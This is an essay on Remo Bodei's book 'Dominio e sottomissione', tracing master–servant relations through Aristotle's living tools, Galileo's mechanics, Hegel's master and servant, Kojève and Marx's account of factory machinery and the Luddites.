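# Remo Bodei on industrial machines, labor and the reversal of master and servant

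## The book and its starting point: the slave as a living tool

Remo Bodei (1938–2019) was an Italian historian of philosophy who taught at the University of Pisa, the Scuola Normale Superiore and the University of California, Los Angeles. He began as a scholar of Hegel and German idealism and later wrote about the passions, memory, delirium and everyday objects. In the obituary *Remo Bodei ha lasciato andare la gomena della vita*, Rigotti (2019) credits him with inventing the philosophy festival held in the squares of Modena, Carpi and Sassuolo since 2001.

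Bodei's last book, *Dominio e sottomissione* ("Domination and Submission"), appeared in the year he died. It traces the relationship between those who command and those who serve from ancient slavery through factory machinery to artificial intelligence. The book includes machines because they took over work that slaves once did, and Bodei asks what happens to the relationship when the servant is a device.

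The project was more than forty years old by then. Arces (2020), in *Metamorfosi di un rapporto di potere asimmetrico*, traces it to a study Bodei planned in the 1970s of the chapter on lordship and servitude in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. The plan grew and changed direction. In *Dominio y sometimiento*, the Spanish edition, Bodei (2022) compares his method to film montage. Rather than write a continuous history, he picks exemplary situations from distant periods, deliberately leaves the gaps between them open, and compares them to show how power relations have changed. Borsari (2020), in *Natura e animalità*, reports Bodei's warning that the topics only appear isolated.

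Four chapters deal with machines and labor. Chapter 8 runs from Greek mechanical marvels to Galileo, and chapter 9 covers what its title calls the dark side of the Industrial Revolution. Chapter 11 is about machines and "wage slavery", the claim that need compels a legally free worker to serve whoever owns the means of production. Chapter 14 is about working time. Of the chapters in between, chapter 10 covers the slave plantations of the United States, and chapters 12 and 13 cover artificial intelligence.

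### Aristotle's tools

According to Bodei, Aristotle influenced Western culture for millennia with the idea that a minority of people who are free by nature should govern a majority who are slaves by nature. The part of Aristotle's argument that relates to machines is in the first book of the *Politics* and begins with household management.

A household needs property and tools to live. A tool, in Greek *organon*, can be lifeless or alive. Aristotle writes that for the pilot of a ship, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the lookout a living one. The slave is also a living tool. He is property, as a rudder is, but he can pick up other tools and use them when his owner tells him to. Aristotle thinks a household needs such a person because, as Baccelli (2024) summarizes the passage in *Schiavi per natura, schiavi per legge*, lifeless tools cannot carry out commands by themselves.

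The next sentence interests Bodei most, and Fussi (2020) quotes it in full in *La schiavitù e la sua giustificazione*. Master builders would need no laborers, and masters no slaves, if every tool could do its job on command or by sensing in advance what its user wanted, and if shuttles wove cloth and plectra played the lyre with nobody holding them. Such tools would be like the statues of Daedalus, or the tripods of Hephaestus that rolled into the assembly of the gods on their own.

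This explains why somebody has to be a slave, but not why one person should be a slave and another his owner. To explain that, Aristotle turns to *logos*, the Greek word for both reason and speech. Bodei uses it to mean the knowledge of ends and means that entitles someone to command. On this view, the natural slave has enough reason to understand an order but too little to decide its purpose, so his master does the planning. Bodei notes that slaveholders thought of dogs and horses in much the same way, as able to follow instructions but unable to run their own lives.

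Fussi points out that understanding an order and carrying it out already requires reason, which Aristotle's comparison of the slave to a mere body leaves out. Some slaves worked as teachers and were better educated than their owners. Aristotle concedes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a master can be friends with a slave, though only with the slave as a man. Fussi answers that if the slave is worthy of friendship as a man, the claim that he is inferior by nature is false.

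A good enough loom would defeat the argument about shuttles, which concerns the need for slaves, but not the argument about *logos*, which concerns fitness to rule. An Aristotelian who owned self-weaving shuttles could still hold that some people are better off taking orders.

Aristotle did not expect to face that situation. He took his examples of self-moving tools from myth, and Fussi reads them as the exception that confirms the rule, because slavery would end if tools behaved like the statues of Daedalus, and they don't. Arces reports a similar verdict from Bodei, that this would be an "impossible overturning of the nature of things". Bodei suspects that the idea came from a joke. In *The Beasts*, a play by Crates of Athens, a comic playwright of the generation before Aristophanes, utensils come when their owner calls. Rigotti adds that the bread kneads itself, the fish grills itself,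 and the soap, sponge and sandals arrive unaided at bath time.

Aristotle's conditional about the shuttle can still be true, even though he thought it idle. In the *Ethics* he writes that the slave is a living tool and the tool a lifeless slave. By this definition, a tool that works on command is a replacement for the slave. The shuttle passage is better read as a description of the role a machine would have to fill than as a prophecy of automation, which is how modern readers tend to take it.

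The parallel with industrial machines is slightly imperfect. Right after the shuttles, Aristotle adds that a slave is properly an assistant in living, not in making things. He compares the slave to a bed or a garment, which people simply use, rather than to a shuttle, which produces cloth. But real Greek slaves dug silver, worked the fields and made goods for sale. Aristotle largely leaves out these productive slaves, the kind industrial machinery would later replace. Fussi notes that Bodei sees ideology in this omission.

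### Why the machines took so long

Bodei notes that Greek and Roman engineers built machines, including the lever, wedge, pulley, screw and inclined plane, and compound devices such as the crane and the catapult. They also built automata that used compressed hot air to make wooden doves fly, temple doors open and metal statues play instruments. These were meant to amuse and unsettle people. According to Bodei, the first automatic device with a direct economic use was the watermill with a vertical wheel, which appeared at the end of the Roman republic and relieved the slave women who had previously ground grain by hand.

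He gives two explanations for the delay. One is how the Greeks thought about machines. Their word *mechane* meant cunning, and they regarded a machine as a trick played on nature to get a large effect from a small cause, against the natural order. They therefore excluded mechanics from the real sciences, mathematics and astronomy, and ranked its practitioners socially below those of the liberal arts. The historian of philosophy Marco Sgarbi points out that Guidobaldo del Monte, Galileo's friend and teacher, still had to defend the word "mechanic" in his 1577 treatise because many people took it as an insult.

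The other explanation is cost. In a passage Fussi quotes, Bodei argues that ancient states went to war partly to get workers who received only their keep, and that this supply removed the interest in developing machines to replace them. On this account, the causation is circular. Aristotle thought households needed slaves because tools could not work unaided, but nobody tried very hard to make tools that could because households had slaves.

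Galileo Galilei rejected the idea that machines trick nature. In *Le mecaniche* (electronic edition of 1998), written around 1600, he complains of engineers who promise princes the impossible because they mistakenly believe a machine lets a small force overcome a large resistance, "deceiving, in a certain way," nature. Gatto (2017) takes Galileo's warning as a title, *It Is Impossible to Deceive Nature*, and treats *Le mecaniche* as a bridge between the older science of weights and modern statics.

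A lever shows the point with numbers. Let the long arm be four times the length of the short one, and put a stone weighing 400 newtons (about 40 kilograms) on the short end. A push of 100 newtons on the long end, a quarter of the weight, balances the stone, and a touch more lifts it. But to raise the stone 10 centimeters, the hand has to travel 40. Multiply force by distance and both sides come to the same figure:

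100 N × 0.4 m = 400 N × 0.1 m = 40 joules

The user gains in force exactly what he loses in distance. In Galileo's example, the lever's arms are in a ratio of five to one. Galileo adds that if the user cuts the load into five pieces and lifts them one at a time with arms of equal length, the same force, moving at the same speed over the same total distance, finishes in the same time. The long arm's only advantage is the convenience of moving the load in one piece.

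Galileo gives three reasons for using machines. First, a person may have plenty of time but little force, and a load that cannot be divided. Second, a machine may work where simpler tools cannot. For example, a pump can reach the last few centimeters of water in a ship's hold, which are too shallow for a bucket. Third, and he thinks this is the greatest benefit, machines can replace human force with a cheaper source. A river costs little or nothing, and a horse can outpull eight men or more but costs far less to feed than they do. The comparison applies to slaves as well as hired workers, since slaves received only their upkeep.

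The horse has strength but lacks *discorso*, the reasoning by which a man drawing water knows how to grasp the bucket, when to tip it and when to go back for more. The mechanic must therefore supply what the animal lacks, with devices arranged so that pulling alone does the whole job. Aristotle believed that work of this sort needed a tool that understands orders. Galileo gets around this requirement because someone has to understand the task only once, when designing the machine, and brute force is enough to run it afterward.

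According to an unsigned synopsis of *Dominio e sottomissione*, Bodei's eighth chapter says that the ancients could exploit nature only through beings that understand commands, namely slaves and animals. From Galileo on, the synopsis continues, people could command nature directly if they learned its language, mathematics. In his introduction, Bodei writes that Galileo showed mechanics to be "rational" and that its cunning lies in saving human and animal energy by cheaper means. The point about saving animal energy goes slightly beyond Galileo, whose favorite example puts an animal to work.

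It also gives him rather too much credit. Archimedes had already proved the law of the lever in strict mathematical terms in the third century BC, as the Musei Capitolini in Rome note in an account of his Renaissance admirers. The Greeks therefore had the theory of at least one basic machine, which supports Bodei's explanation from cheap labor and counts somewhat against the one from cunning.

### Did machines end slavery?

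Bodei's boldest historical claim, made in half a sentence of the introduction, is that the first Industrial Revolution practically eliminated slavery, which by then had no economic use. In his review, Arces says more cautiously that the growth of machine civilization made mass slavery less and less profitable. If either version is right, history bears out Aristotle's idea that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

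Cotton is the obvious test, because in that industry the mechanical shuttles came before slavery ended. Spinning machines spread through British mills from the 1770s, and in 1793 Eli Whitney's gin mechanized the separation of seed from fiber, but no machine could yet pick cotton. The US census counted about 700,000 slaves in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860, and cotton was the main reason for the increase. War and a constitutional amendment ended American slavery in 1865. Mechanical pickers took over the harvest only in the mid-twentieth century.

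So for some seventy years the best textile machinery in the world increased the demand for slaves. A machine saves labor at the stage of production it takes over, but by making the product cheaper it can raise the demand for labor at the stages before and after. Aristotle's sentence holds only if all the tools move by themselves. When machines took over weaving but not field work, planters wanted more slaves than before.

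Bodei knew at least part of this. According to the synopsis, he says the work of cotton slaves in the United States became even more crushing in the industrial period, as did that of other workers who had to keep up with machines. He also cites the 2018 Global Slavery Index, which puts the number of people still in slavery at 40.3 million.

The longer history of slavery also counts against the claim. Baccelli points out that slavery had already declined in Europe in late antiquity, without machinery playing a part. Trade collapsed, Roman conquests stopped, and landowners found other forms of bound labor cheaper because they did not have to keep the worker alive. At the start of the modern era, slavery returned on an enormous scale, first with Portuguese raids on the West African coast and soon in the Americas. Prices explain a good deal of this, and much more than the state of technology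 does.

A narrower claim survives, that an owner loses his economic reason to keep slaves for a task when a machine can do all of it for less than their upkeep. Whether he then frees them, sells them or gives them other work depends on law, politics and the slaves themselves. Bodei devotes a chapter to slave revolts, with Haiti as the first state that slaves founded. His montage is good at showing that machines came to fill the role slaves had held, but showing that machines caused the slaves' displacement would take a different kind of history.

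### The question in the introduction

Bodei lists, among the problems that intelligent devices now pose, the dilemma of whether robots, computers and similar apparatus will end up dominating us and, in effect, make us their slaves. He attributes this fear to "some" people and does not say that he shares it.

Slaveholders had a similar fear of their slaves. Bodei describes the ancient slave as living close to his master yet counting as a potential enemy inside the house. But the slave was dangerous because he had a will of his own, which his owner could suppress but never quite remove. Levers and power looms have no will, so on Aristotle's terms a machine, as a lifeless slave, should be safer than a human one.

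Bodei's doubt starts from recent machines taking over more than physical work. Fondazione Pirelli's *Slaves or masters?*, a short notice of the book, quotes his reworking of the Gospel of John, in which he asks what would change if the *logos* had become a machine instead of flesh. Rigotti sees two ways people might become slaves to machines. In one, the new tools acquire a will as well as intelligence, and rebel. In the other, which doesn't require machines to have a will, they take over people's work and leave people guided, looked after and relieved of responsibility, like infants.

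## Hegel's master and servant, and whether a machine can take part

If people can become dependent on machines that have no will, the nearest philosophical model is a master who loses his independence to a servant who never rebels. G. W. F. Hegel described such a pair, whom he called *Herr* and *Knecht*, in 1807, in the chapter that Bodei set out to study in the 1970s. English writers often translate *Knecht* as "slave". The Cambridge Blog points out that the word does not have to mean this, although Hegel's servant has no rights and no contract with his master.

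### The fight, the service and the work

In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, the sequence starts from desire. Someone who eats an apple shows that the apple counts for nothing against him. But then the apple is gone, and when he gets hungry again he has to repeat the demonstration. To be lastingly sure of himself, he needs something that can yield to him without disappearing, and only another self-aware being can do that. He needs what Hegel calls recognition, the acknowledgment of one free, self-aware being by another.

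When two such beings meet, each is certain of its own freedom but looks to the other like one more living thing. To prove that it is more than that, each must show that it values something above staying alive, so it risks its own life and tries to kill the other. Hegel allows that someone who has never taken this risk can still count as a person, but not as a fully independent self-awareness.

A fight to the death defeats its own purpose, because a dead opponent can't recognize anyone. A relationship begins only if one of the two fears death enough to give in and serve in exchange for his life. Bodei recalls the etymology from Roman law that derives *servus* from *servare*, to preserve, as if the victor had spared his enemy in return for slavery.

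In *Hegel's economics during the Jena period*, the Hungarian Marxist philosopher Georg Lukacs (1938) traces the subjugation itself to Hobbes's war of all against all and finds nothing new in it. He thinks the important part is how Hegel brings in the world of things. The master wants to enjoy things, but things resist. Someone has to fell, season and plane the timber before anyone can sit at a table. So the master puts the servant between himself and the thing. The servant deals with its resistance, and the master receives it finished and "enjoys it without reserve".

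Although the master now seems to have everything, the recognition he gets is worth little because it comes only from someone he does not recognize in return. His satisfactions also vanish as he enjoys them, so he leaves no mark on the world.

The servant does better than the master. When he faced death, he feared for his whole existence, and Hegel thinks this fear loosened his hold on everything he had taken to be fixed. Service then makes him set aside his own wishes day after day, which turns a single shock into a discipline. Finally, he works on things he is not allowed to consume. Hegel calls labor "desire restrained and checked". A servant who builds a table for someone else puts his effort into its shape, and he sees his own independence in the table that lasts. Hegel adds that work has this effect only on someone who has known the fear. Without it, the worker acquires a skill that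 gives him power over some things, but he remains merely stubborn.

The master and servant do not change places in Hegel's reversal. The seemingly independent master turns out to depend on the servant for his goods and his standing, while the servant, who seemed little more than a tool, becomes aware of himself as independent. Hegel turns next to Stoicism, a freedom of thought that a man can have in chains. The French Hegel scholar Jean Hyppolite (1973) goes further than this section of Hegel when he writes in *Studies on Marx and Hegel* that the working slave "ends by dominating the master". Cortella is closer to it in *L'esposizione di un fallimento*, where he treats the episode as a failure of recognition for both parties.

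In his later *Philosophy of Mind*, Hegel moves from the master and servant to a universal self-awareness, in which free people recognize each other. A servant who only took over command would have the same problem as the old master.

### Bodei, Kojève and the end of history

Bodei titles his chapter on the subject "Historicity of Slavery", and in the heading of its opening section he asks whether a "master-servant" dialectic exists at all. Arces reports that Bodei finds in Hegel a theory of how social hierarchies arose from an initial act of violence, and of the forms of domination that led up to the self-awareness needed for freedom. Servitude is therefore historical. Hegel's servant became one in a fight and can stop being one, unlike Aristotle's natural slave, who could never be anything else.

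A historical account of slavery can still excuse much of it. Hegel told his students that humanity had freed itself through slavery rather than from it. He also said that those who remain slaves suffer no absolute injustice, because they lacked the courage to risk their lives for freedom. He called slavery unjust in itself but preferred gradual to sudden abolition. Bodei objects to the idea of freedom behind such remarks. In a passage Borsari quotes, he calls the model of humanity based on defying death heroic, sacrificial and "substantially aristocratic".

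Bodei also rejects the common reading of the servant as an industrial worker in disguise, whom he calls the "crypto-proletarian slave" in another heading. According to the Cambridge Blog, Marxists, not Marx himself, made the reversal a central message of the *Phenomenology*. There are good reasons to resist their reading. Hegel's servant enters service through a fight and has no wage. He also shapes a whole object and recognizes himself in it, which a worker who spends the day on one small part of a product can hardly do.

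On Bodei's reading, each person in modern civil society is both master and servant. The baker works to satisfy the shoemaker's needs and lives off the shoemaker's work. They need each other, though neither has beaten the other in a fight. In such a market, people already depend on others without being under their personal command, which matters when a person depends on a machine.

The most influential version of the reading that Bodei opposes came from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who taught a seminar on the *Phenomenology* in Paris from 1933 to 1939. Lanzillo (2020), in *La dialettica signoria-servitù e il desiderio di riconoscimento*, lists Jacques Lacan, Georges Bataille, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Raymond Aron among those who attended. Kojève's published lectures open with *A guisa di introduzione*, his annotated translation of the section on master and servant, under a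 motto from Marx about labor as the essence of man. Lanzillo notes that by starting there Kojève skipped Hegel's preceding discussion of life, and she thinks he did so deliberately. Hegel had treated nature and history as stages of one process, but Kojève separated them and held that only history is dialectical.

For Kojève, people become human when they risk their lives for something no animal wants, which is to be wanted by another person. The struggle for recognition starts history, and the servant's labor moves it forward. Madonna, in *La Begierde nella "Fenomenologia dello spirito" di Hegel*, quotes his definition of history as "the history of the working Servant". History ends when everyone is a recognized citizen of one universal state. People then have nothing left to fight for and live on as animals in harmony with nature. Kojève at first thought postwar American consumers had come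 closest to this condition. He partly changed his mind after a trip to Japan in 1959, because he thought the tea ceremony and similar refinements showed that people could stay human without historical struggle.

Bodei once remarked that Kojève's Hegelianism was almost "another philosophy" that had formed around Hegel's name, according to a second-hand quotation in Madonna. He is more generous in *Dominio e sottomissione*. Borsari reports that Bodei credits Kojève with a strong analysis of the step from animal feeling to self-awareness, and takes seriously his question about whether consumerism makes people animals again. But Bodei thinks the problem now has a different form, with insecurity about the future in place of the contentment Kojève expected. He asks whether a "decivilization" has begun, in which people give up rational autonomy to satisfy narrower material and psychological needs.

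The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama revived Kojève's thesis around the end of the Cold War. He argued that liberal democracy satisfies the desire for recognition better than any rival, so history was over in the sense of a contest between systems. Bodei replies that neither man's forecast came true, and he titles the last section of his chapter "History has not ended". This is a fair judgment of the predictions, but it does not refute Kojève's worry about consumption, because people can lose the habit of governing themselves whether or not history has a final stage.

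Bodei brings machines into this argument in his next chapter, through a thought experiment that Borsari describes. He imagines machines meeting everyone's basic needs, so that nobody has to risk his life to rise above the animals, and asks whether people would still have to fight each other over scarce resources. He thinks greater security could at least weaken the instinct of self-preservation that sets them against each other. Hegel's fighters, however, want recognition, which they would not get from having their basic needs met. Bodei partly answers this difficulty by counting meaning among the needs that society would have to satisfy, but it is hard to see how a machine would supply it.

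### A servant that fears nothing

If a machine takes the servant's place, Hegel's sequence fails at the first step. A power loom does not want recognition, so it has no reason to fight. It has no life to prefer to freedom, so it cannot surrender. It has no appetite to restrain, so weaving does not discipline it, and it never sees itself in the cloth. Its owner gets no recognition from it either, not even the inadequate kind a master gets from a servant. Building a loom that bowed would not change this, because the owner would know that an engineer had made it bow.

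A machine that had desires and dreaded being switched off could perhaps fill the servant's role, but it would then be another self-aware being, and its owner would have a servant in the full sense. The puzzle about tools is how a reversal could happen when they have no desires, dread or self-awareness.

The article *Vita e dominio* (2018) distinguishes two sides of domination in Hegel's figure of master and servant. One is the unequal recognition between the parties, and the other is the material benefit that the dominant party can extract because of this inequality. A machine has no part in the unequal recognition, but it can provide the benefit. Like the master, its user enjoys the result while leaving the work on resistant material to something else. He therefore also risks losing what the master lost, the experience of doing that work himself.

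### The deceit that rebounds

Hegel had put tools in this position before he wrote the *Phenomenology*. In his 1805–06 Jena lectures, which Lukacs quotes at length in *Labour and the problem of teleology* (1938), Hegel says of the tool, "I have interposed cunning between myself and external objects". In the *Phenomenology* he uses almost the same wording for the master, who interposes the servant between the thing and himself.

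The tool wears out in place of the hand, but it is inert, and the person using it still gets blisters. Hegel then considers tools that move themselves, powered by a watch spring, water or wind. These forces act blindly, and a person who arranges them well can make them do what he wants while he "simply looks on". Hegel agrees with Galileo that this does not violate nature's laws. As Lukacs explains, the worker adds nothing to those laws and only produces effects that would otherwise have occurred by chance or not at all. In a marginal note, Hegel dismisses regret for the tamed river as "puerile sentimentality".

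Hegel had been gloomier two years earlier, in his Jena lectures of 1803–04. There he says that the deceit people practice on nature with machines takes its revenge on them. The more they subdue nature, the lower they sink. A machine only postpones the need to work, and the work that remains becomes more machinelike. It reduces labor for society as a whole, but the individual has to work more because each hour of his work is worth less. Hegel took the example of pin manufacture from Adam Smith and concluded that a factory worker's skill shrinks and his mind grows dull. He also noticed that a change in a distant place can suddenly make a whole class of workers useless.

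Hegel drew these conclusions mostly from reading economists. Deng (2024), in *Hegel on the Steam-Engine*, finds that Hegel wrote thoroughly about steam and machines but never explicitly discussed the steam engine as a complete concept. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel writes more calmly that dividing work into simple enough motions eventually allows a person to step aside and let a machine take over.

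Bodei heads one section of his chapter on machines and wage slavery "The cunning of labor", a phrase that fits Hegel's Jena lectures well. D'Hondt (1995), in *La ruse de la raison*, distinguishes this cunning of human labor toward nature from Hegel's better-known "cunning of reason", which governs the human world. Bodei had published on Hegel's economic thought for decades, as the posthumous collection *Economia politica e tempo della storia* (2023) shows. His heading probably draws on the Jena lectures, but it does not identify which passage he had in mind.

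Bodei comes closer to the darker lectures in a 1998 essay. Borsari quotes his suggestion that Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* contains an implicit reading of master and servant very different from Kojève's. This reading concerns the relation between human beings and nature. People become conscious of themselves by separating themselves from nature and mastering it, and they forget that they still depend on it. Bodei calls the book's picture of reason at times a caricature, and Borsari warns against attributing the book's conclusions to him. Still, this reading suits machines better than the fight between two people does, because nature, like a machine, can't surrender or demand recognition.

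### A joiner and his router

Suppose a joiner has spent years learning to cut dovetails, the interlocking joints at the corners of a drawer. He has learned how hard to press, which way the grain will split, and how close to the line to saw. He can see his skill in a finished drawer, much as Hegel's servant can see his own in what he makes. Then the joiner buys a computer-guided router. He enters the board's thickness and the joint spacing, and the machine cuts the dovetails more evenly than he ever did.

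Suppose a router cuts the time a woodworker needs to make the joints for one drawer from an hour to five minutes. At first he is better off. But other workshops buy the same router, and if the price of the work falls in proportion to the time, he has to spend the full hour cutting joints for twelve drawers to earn what one used to bring him. This is Hegel's point about labor for the whole and labor for the individual, although in practice prices rarely fall that far.

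Ten years later the cabinetmaker's hands are out of practice, and his apprentice has never learned to cut a dovetail. When the router breaks, work stops until a technician arrives. The cabinetmaker has also begun to design drawers around the joints the router can make. Hyppolite writes that in Hegel every means, machines included, "becomes a substantial end", and something like that has happened in this workshop.

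The joiner now depends on the router as Hegel's master depends on his servant, but nobody has gained what the servant gains through work. The router has gained no sense of its own independence. Only the engineers who designed it and the technician who repairs it have learned something from resistant material.

Such a loss is not inevitable. A joiner who keeps cutting some joints by hand, or uses the time he saves to attempt furniture that was beyond him before, is still forming himself through work. He can also depend on a machine without being subject to it, just as many people depend on glasses to read. A human servant has some power over a master who depends on him because he can refuse to work. A router can break down, but it can't use the joiner's dependence to bargain with him. The company that sells its software can, and if no other software will run the machine, the joiner will probably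 pay what it asks.

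## Marx's factory: how the worker becomes an appendage of the machine

The joiner owns his router, so he can switch it off when he chooses, or sell it. A worker in a nineteenth-century cotton mill tended machines that belonged to someone else, who also decided how fast and how long they ran. Karl Marx thought this difference explained most of what machines did to the people who worked with them. Bodei relies heavily on Marx in chapters 9 and 11, where headings such as "Machines and natural energies" and "Production of machines by means of machines" are Marx's topics almost word for word.

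### From the pin to the power loom

The division of labor came before the machines. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes a workshop where one man draws the wire for a pin, another straightens it, a third cuts it, a fourth points it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith estimated that an untrained man working alone might make one pin a day and certainly couldn't make twenty. Ten men who split the work made about 48,000 a day, or 4,800 each.

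Each man in such a workshop repeats one or two gestures, and an engineer can build a gesture that simple into a mechanism. According to the synopsis of *Dominio e sottomissione*, Bodei also thinks that workers whose tasks have become simple gestures are easy to replace with faster and more precise machines. Marx gives an example in *Capital Volume One* (1867). In the old envelope workshops, one man folded the paper, another applied the gum, a third turned the flap and a fourth embossed the emblem. A single machine then took over all these steps and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour.

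For Marx, a tool becomes part of a machine when a mechanism holds it instead of a hand. He rejects the view, held by many people, that a machine differs from a tool because something other than a human being drives it. By that definition, an ox-drawn plow would be a machine, and a loom that weaves 96,000 picks a minute would be a mere tool if one worker turned it by hand. A spinner has only two hands, and people who could spin two threads at once were, Marx writes, almost as rare as people with two heads. The spinning jenny had 12 to 18 spindles from the start. Once fingers no longer guide the thread, the person at the crank supplies only force, which a horse, a river or a steam engine can supply instead. Marx therefore treats the improved steam engine as more a result of the industrial revolution than its cause.

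Fully developed machinery has three parts. A motor supplies the motion, a transmission of shafts, belts and gears distributes it, and working machines act on the material. One engine can drive hundreds of looms. Where material passes from one kind of machine to the next, the numbers and speeds of the machines have to match. The master of a pin workshop had to divide the work to suit human hands, but the designer of a machine system starts from what has to happen to the cotton and puts people wherever the machines still need help. For a time, building the machines still depended on craftsmen, who were always in short supply. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, Henry Maudslay developed a slide rest that held and guided the cutting tool of a lathe. With it, machines could cut accurate parts for other machines.

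By this point the relation between worker and instrument has reversed. The craftsman moves his tool, but Marx writes of the factory worker that "the machine makes use of him" and that he becomes the "living appendage" of a lifeless mechanism. For example, a spinner who followed a pair of spinning mules for twelve hours walked 8 miles in 1815 and 20 miles in 1832, according to figures Lord Ashley gave the House of Commons in 1844.

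Marx had worked out the idea a decade earlier, in notebook pages that appeared in Italian as *Frammento sulle macchine* (2015). A worker normally uses a tool to act on his material, but in the factory he stands between the machine and the material, watching for trouble. The machine now has the skill that used to be his, so Marx calls it the real virtuoso, and the science behind its construction acts on him as an alien power. Hegel's master also placed a servant between himself and the thing, but that servant learned by shaping it with his own hands, while a factory worker who ties broken threads all day has much less to learn.

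### Sixteen hours a day for seven and a half years

Marx opens his chapter with John Stuart Mill's doubt that mechanical inventions had yet lightened anyone's daily toil. He answers that owners install machines to get more unpaid work from each worker, not to lighten his toil. The machines are meant to shorten the part of the day in which he produces the equivalent of his wage, leaving more of it for unpaid work. But this alone doesn't explain why the whole working day also grew longer in the early mills.

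Marx's explanation starts from the cost of the machine. At 300 working days a year, a machine that runs 16 hours a day for 7½ years and one that runs 8 hours a day for 15 years both do 36,000 hours of work and add the same total cost to the cloth. But the owner of the first machine gets his money back in half the time.

An owner who runs his machine longer each day also faces less risk. Suppose two owners each buy a machine for £3,000, and after five years somebody invents a better one that makes both worthless. The owner with the longer working day has used up two-thirds of his machine's working life and loses £1,000, while the other has used only one-third and loses £2,000. Marx calls this loss "moral depreciation", and today people would call it obsolescence. The risk is greatest when a type of machine is new and improvements follow quickly, so that is when owners have the strongest reason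 to lengthen the working day.

Longer hours also increase output without requiring another building or more looms. The cotton manufacturer Henry Ashworth told the economist Nassau Senior that when a laborer puts down his spade, eighteen pence of capital sits idle, but when a worker leaves the mill, £100,000 does.

Marx's other argument for why machines lead to longer working days is weaker, because it depends on his theory that only human work creates profit, which few economists now accept. If 24 workers each give their employer one unpaid hour a day, he gets 24 unpaid hours. If he replaces 22 of them with machines, the remaining two can match that only by working a full twelve-hour day unpaid, which would leave them no wage to live on. He will therefore keep them longer to get as much unpaid work as he can. Marx's argument about recovering the cost of the machine does not depend on this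 theory.

That argument explains why an owner would run his machine for 16 hours, but not why one person had to tend it the whole time, since two people could work eight hours each. Marx knew about shift work, which mill owners used between 1848 and 1850 to get around legal limits. To explain the long working day, he has to add that employers paid by the day and that workers displaced by machines competed for the remaining jobs. They also competed with women and children, whom owners could now hire because the work took less strength. This competition weakened the workers' position, which allowed owners to impose the long hours.

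A law could therefore shorten the working day without removing any looms. In 1844, Robert Gardner cut the day from twelve hours to eleven in his two mills at Preston. In the weaving department, where he left the machinery as it was, output did not fall, and average weekly wages rose slightly, from 10s. 1½d. to 10s. 3½d. But after Parliament limited working hours, manufacturers sped up their machines and gave each worker more of them to mind, so exhaustion offset some of the benefit of the shorter day.

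According to the synopsis, Bodei adopts Marx's conclusion that machines, as "depositories of capital", become the most powerful means of extending the working day beyond any limit. Marx quotes Aristotle's sentence about shuttles that weave by themselves, and remarks sarcastically that the ancients, who knew no political economy, failed to see that machinery is the surest way to lengthen the working day.

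### A master without a face

Capital, in Marx's sense, is money that its owner spends on machines, materials and labor in order to end up with more. A machine is "dead labor", the product of past work, and the people minding it supply the living labor. Bodei restates the result in Aristotle's terms. In a sentence quoted in Baccelli (2024), *La schiavitù dei contemporanei*, he writes that the *logos*, the knowledge of ends and means, now belongs to capital, "an impersonal *despotes*", or master of slaves. The worker again becomes a living tool. Aristotle attributed this condition to the slave's nature, but in the factory it results from the ownership of the machines and the science built into them, which can change.

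The living tool also becomes easier to discard. A worker who has spent his life handling one instrument has only that skill to sell. When a machine takes over that work, he becomes "unsaleable", a word Bodei takes from Marx, who compares such a worker to banknotes withdrawn by a government. This happened to the English hand-loom weavers over several decades. Some of their families lived on 2½ pence a day, and many people starved.

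Bodei titles one section "A master without a face". Hegel's servant feared a particular person. A mill worker also has an identifiable employer, but competition limits what that employer can do. If his competitors run their looms for 16 hours a day and he stops after eight, they can recover their costs sooner and undersell him, so even a kind owner can't do much for his workers for long.

In an essay in *Marx inattuale*, edited by Bellofiore and Fabiani (2018), Luca Micaloni connects this to Marx's description of capital as an "automatic subject". Money repeatedly turns into goods and back into more money, as if it moved by itself. Micaloni treats the automatic system of machines as one form of this subject. The phrase is useful if it isn't taken literally, since capital has no mind. It keeps moving because particular people make decisions, some of which property law and competition reward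 and others they punish. Marx includes such people in his account, noting that the overseer's book of fines has replaced the slave driver's whip.

Marx distinguishes the machine from the use people make of it. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who championed the factory system, had described the factory both as workers tending a system of machines and as a vast automaton with workers among its organs. Marx replies that the first description fits any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits only its use by capital.

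Still, Marx thought one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 solely to arm owners against strikes. After the engineers' strikes of 1851, James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, wanted to depend less on the workers who used his machines, so he brought in automatic machine tools that a boy could supervise. He cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and told a government commission that his profits had risen considerably. In *Marx*, Cengia denies that Marx believed technology drives history by itself, but also rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool, separate from the power relations in which people develop it.

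### Breaking the frames

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, seem to have mistaken the machine for the master, and Marx saw them that way. He writes that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack capital's use of machines rather than the machines themselves.

He underrates the Luddites. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, the stocking frame was more than two centuries old, and the knitters did not object to the machine itself. They mostly broke the frames of employers who cut rates or made shoddy stockings, and often left other frames alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called this "collective bargaining by riot". The workers had no legal union and no vote, so damaging property was one of the few ways they could put pressure on their employers.

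In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. According to the synopsis, Bodei takes this to mean that a machine was now worth as much as a man. But English courts could also hang a man for stealing a sheep. The law protected the frame because it was somebody's property, which fits Marx's view that power lay with the owners of the machines.

Anyone who confuses the machine with the master expects too much from breaking it. An owner who loses a loom can buy another, and he still has the mill, the customers and the right to hire and fire. The Senate of Hamburg had the ribbon loom burned in public, and an imperial edict of 1685 banned it throughout Germany, but Saxony openly allowed its use in 1765.

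Defenders of the factory also confused machinery with the way owners used it. They treated every attack on that use as an attack on machinery itself, and therefore on progress. Marx compares them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*. He imagines Sikes telling a jury that the knife is to blame for the cut throat and asking whether they want to abolish knives.

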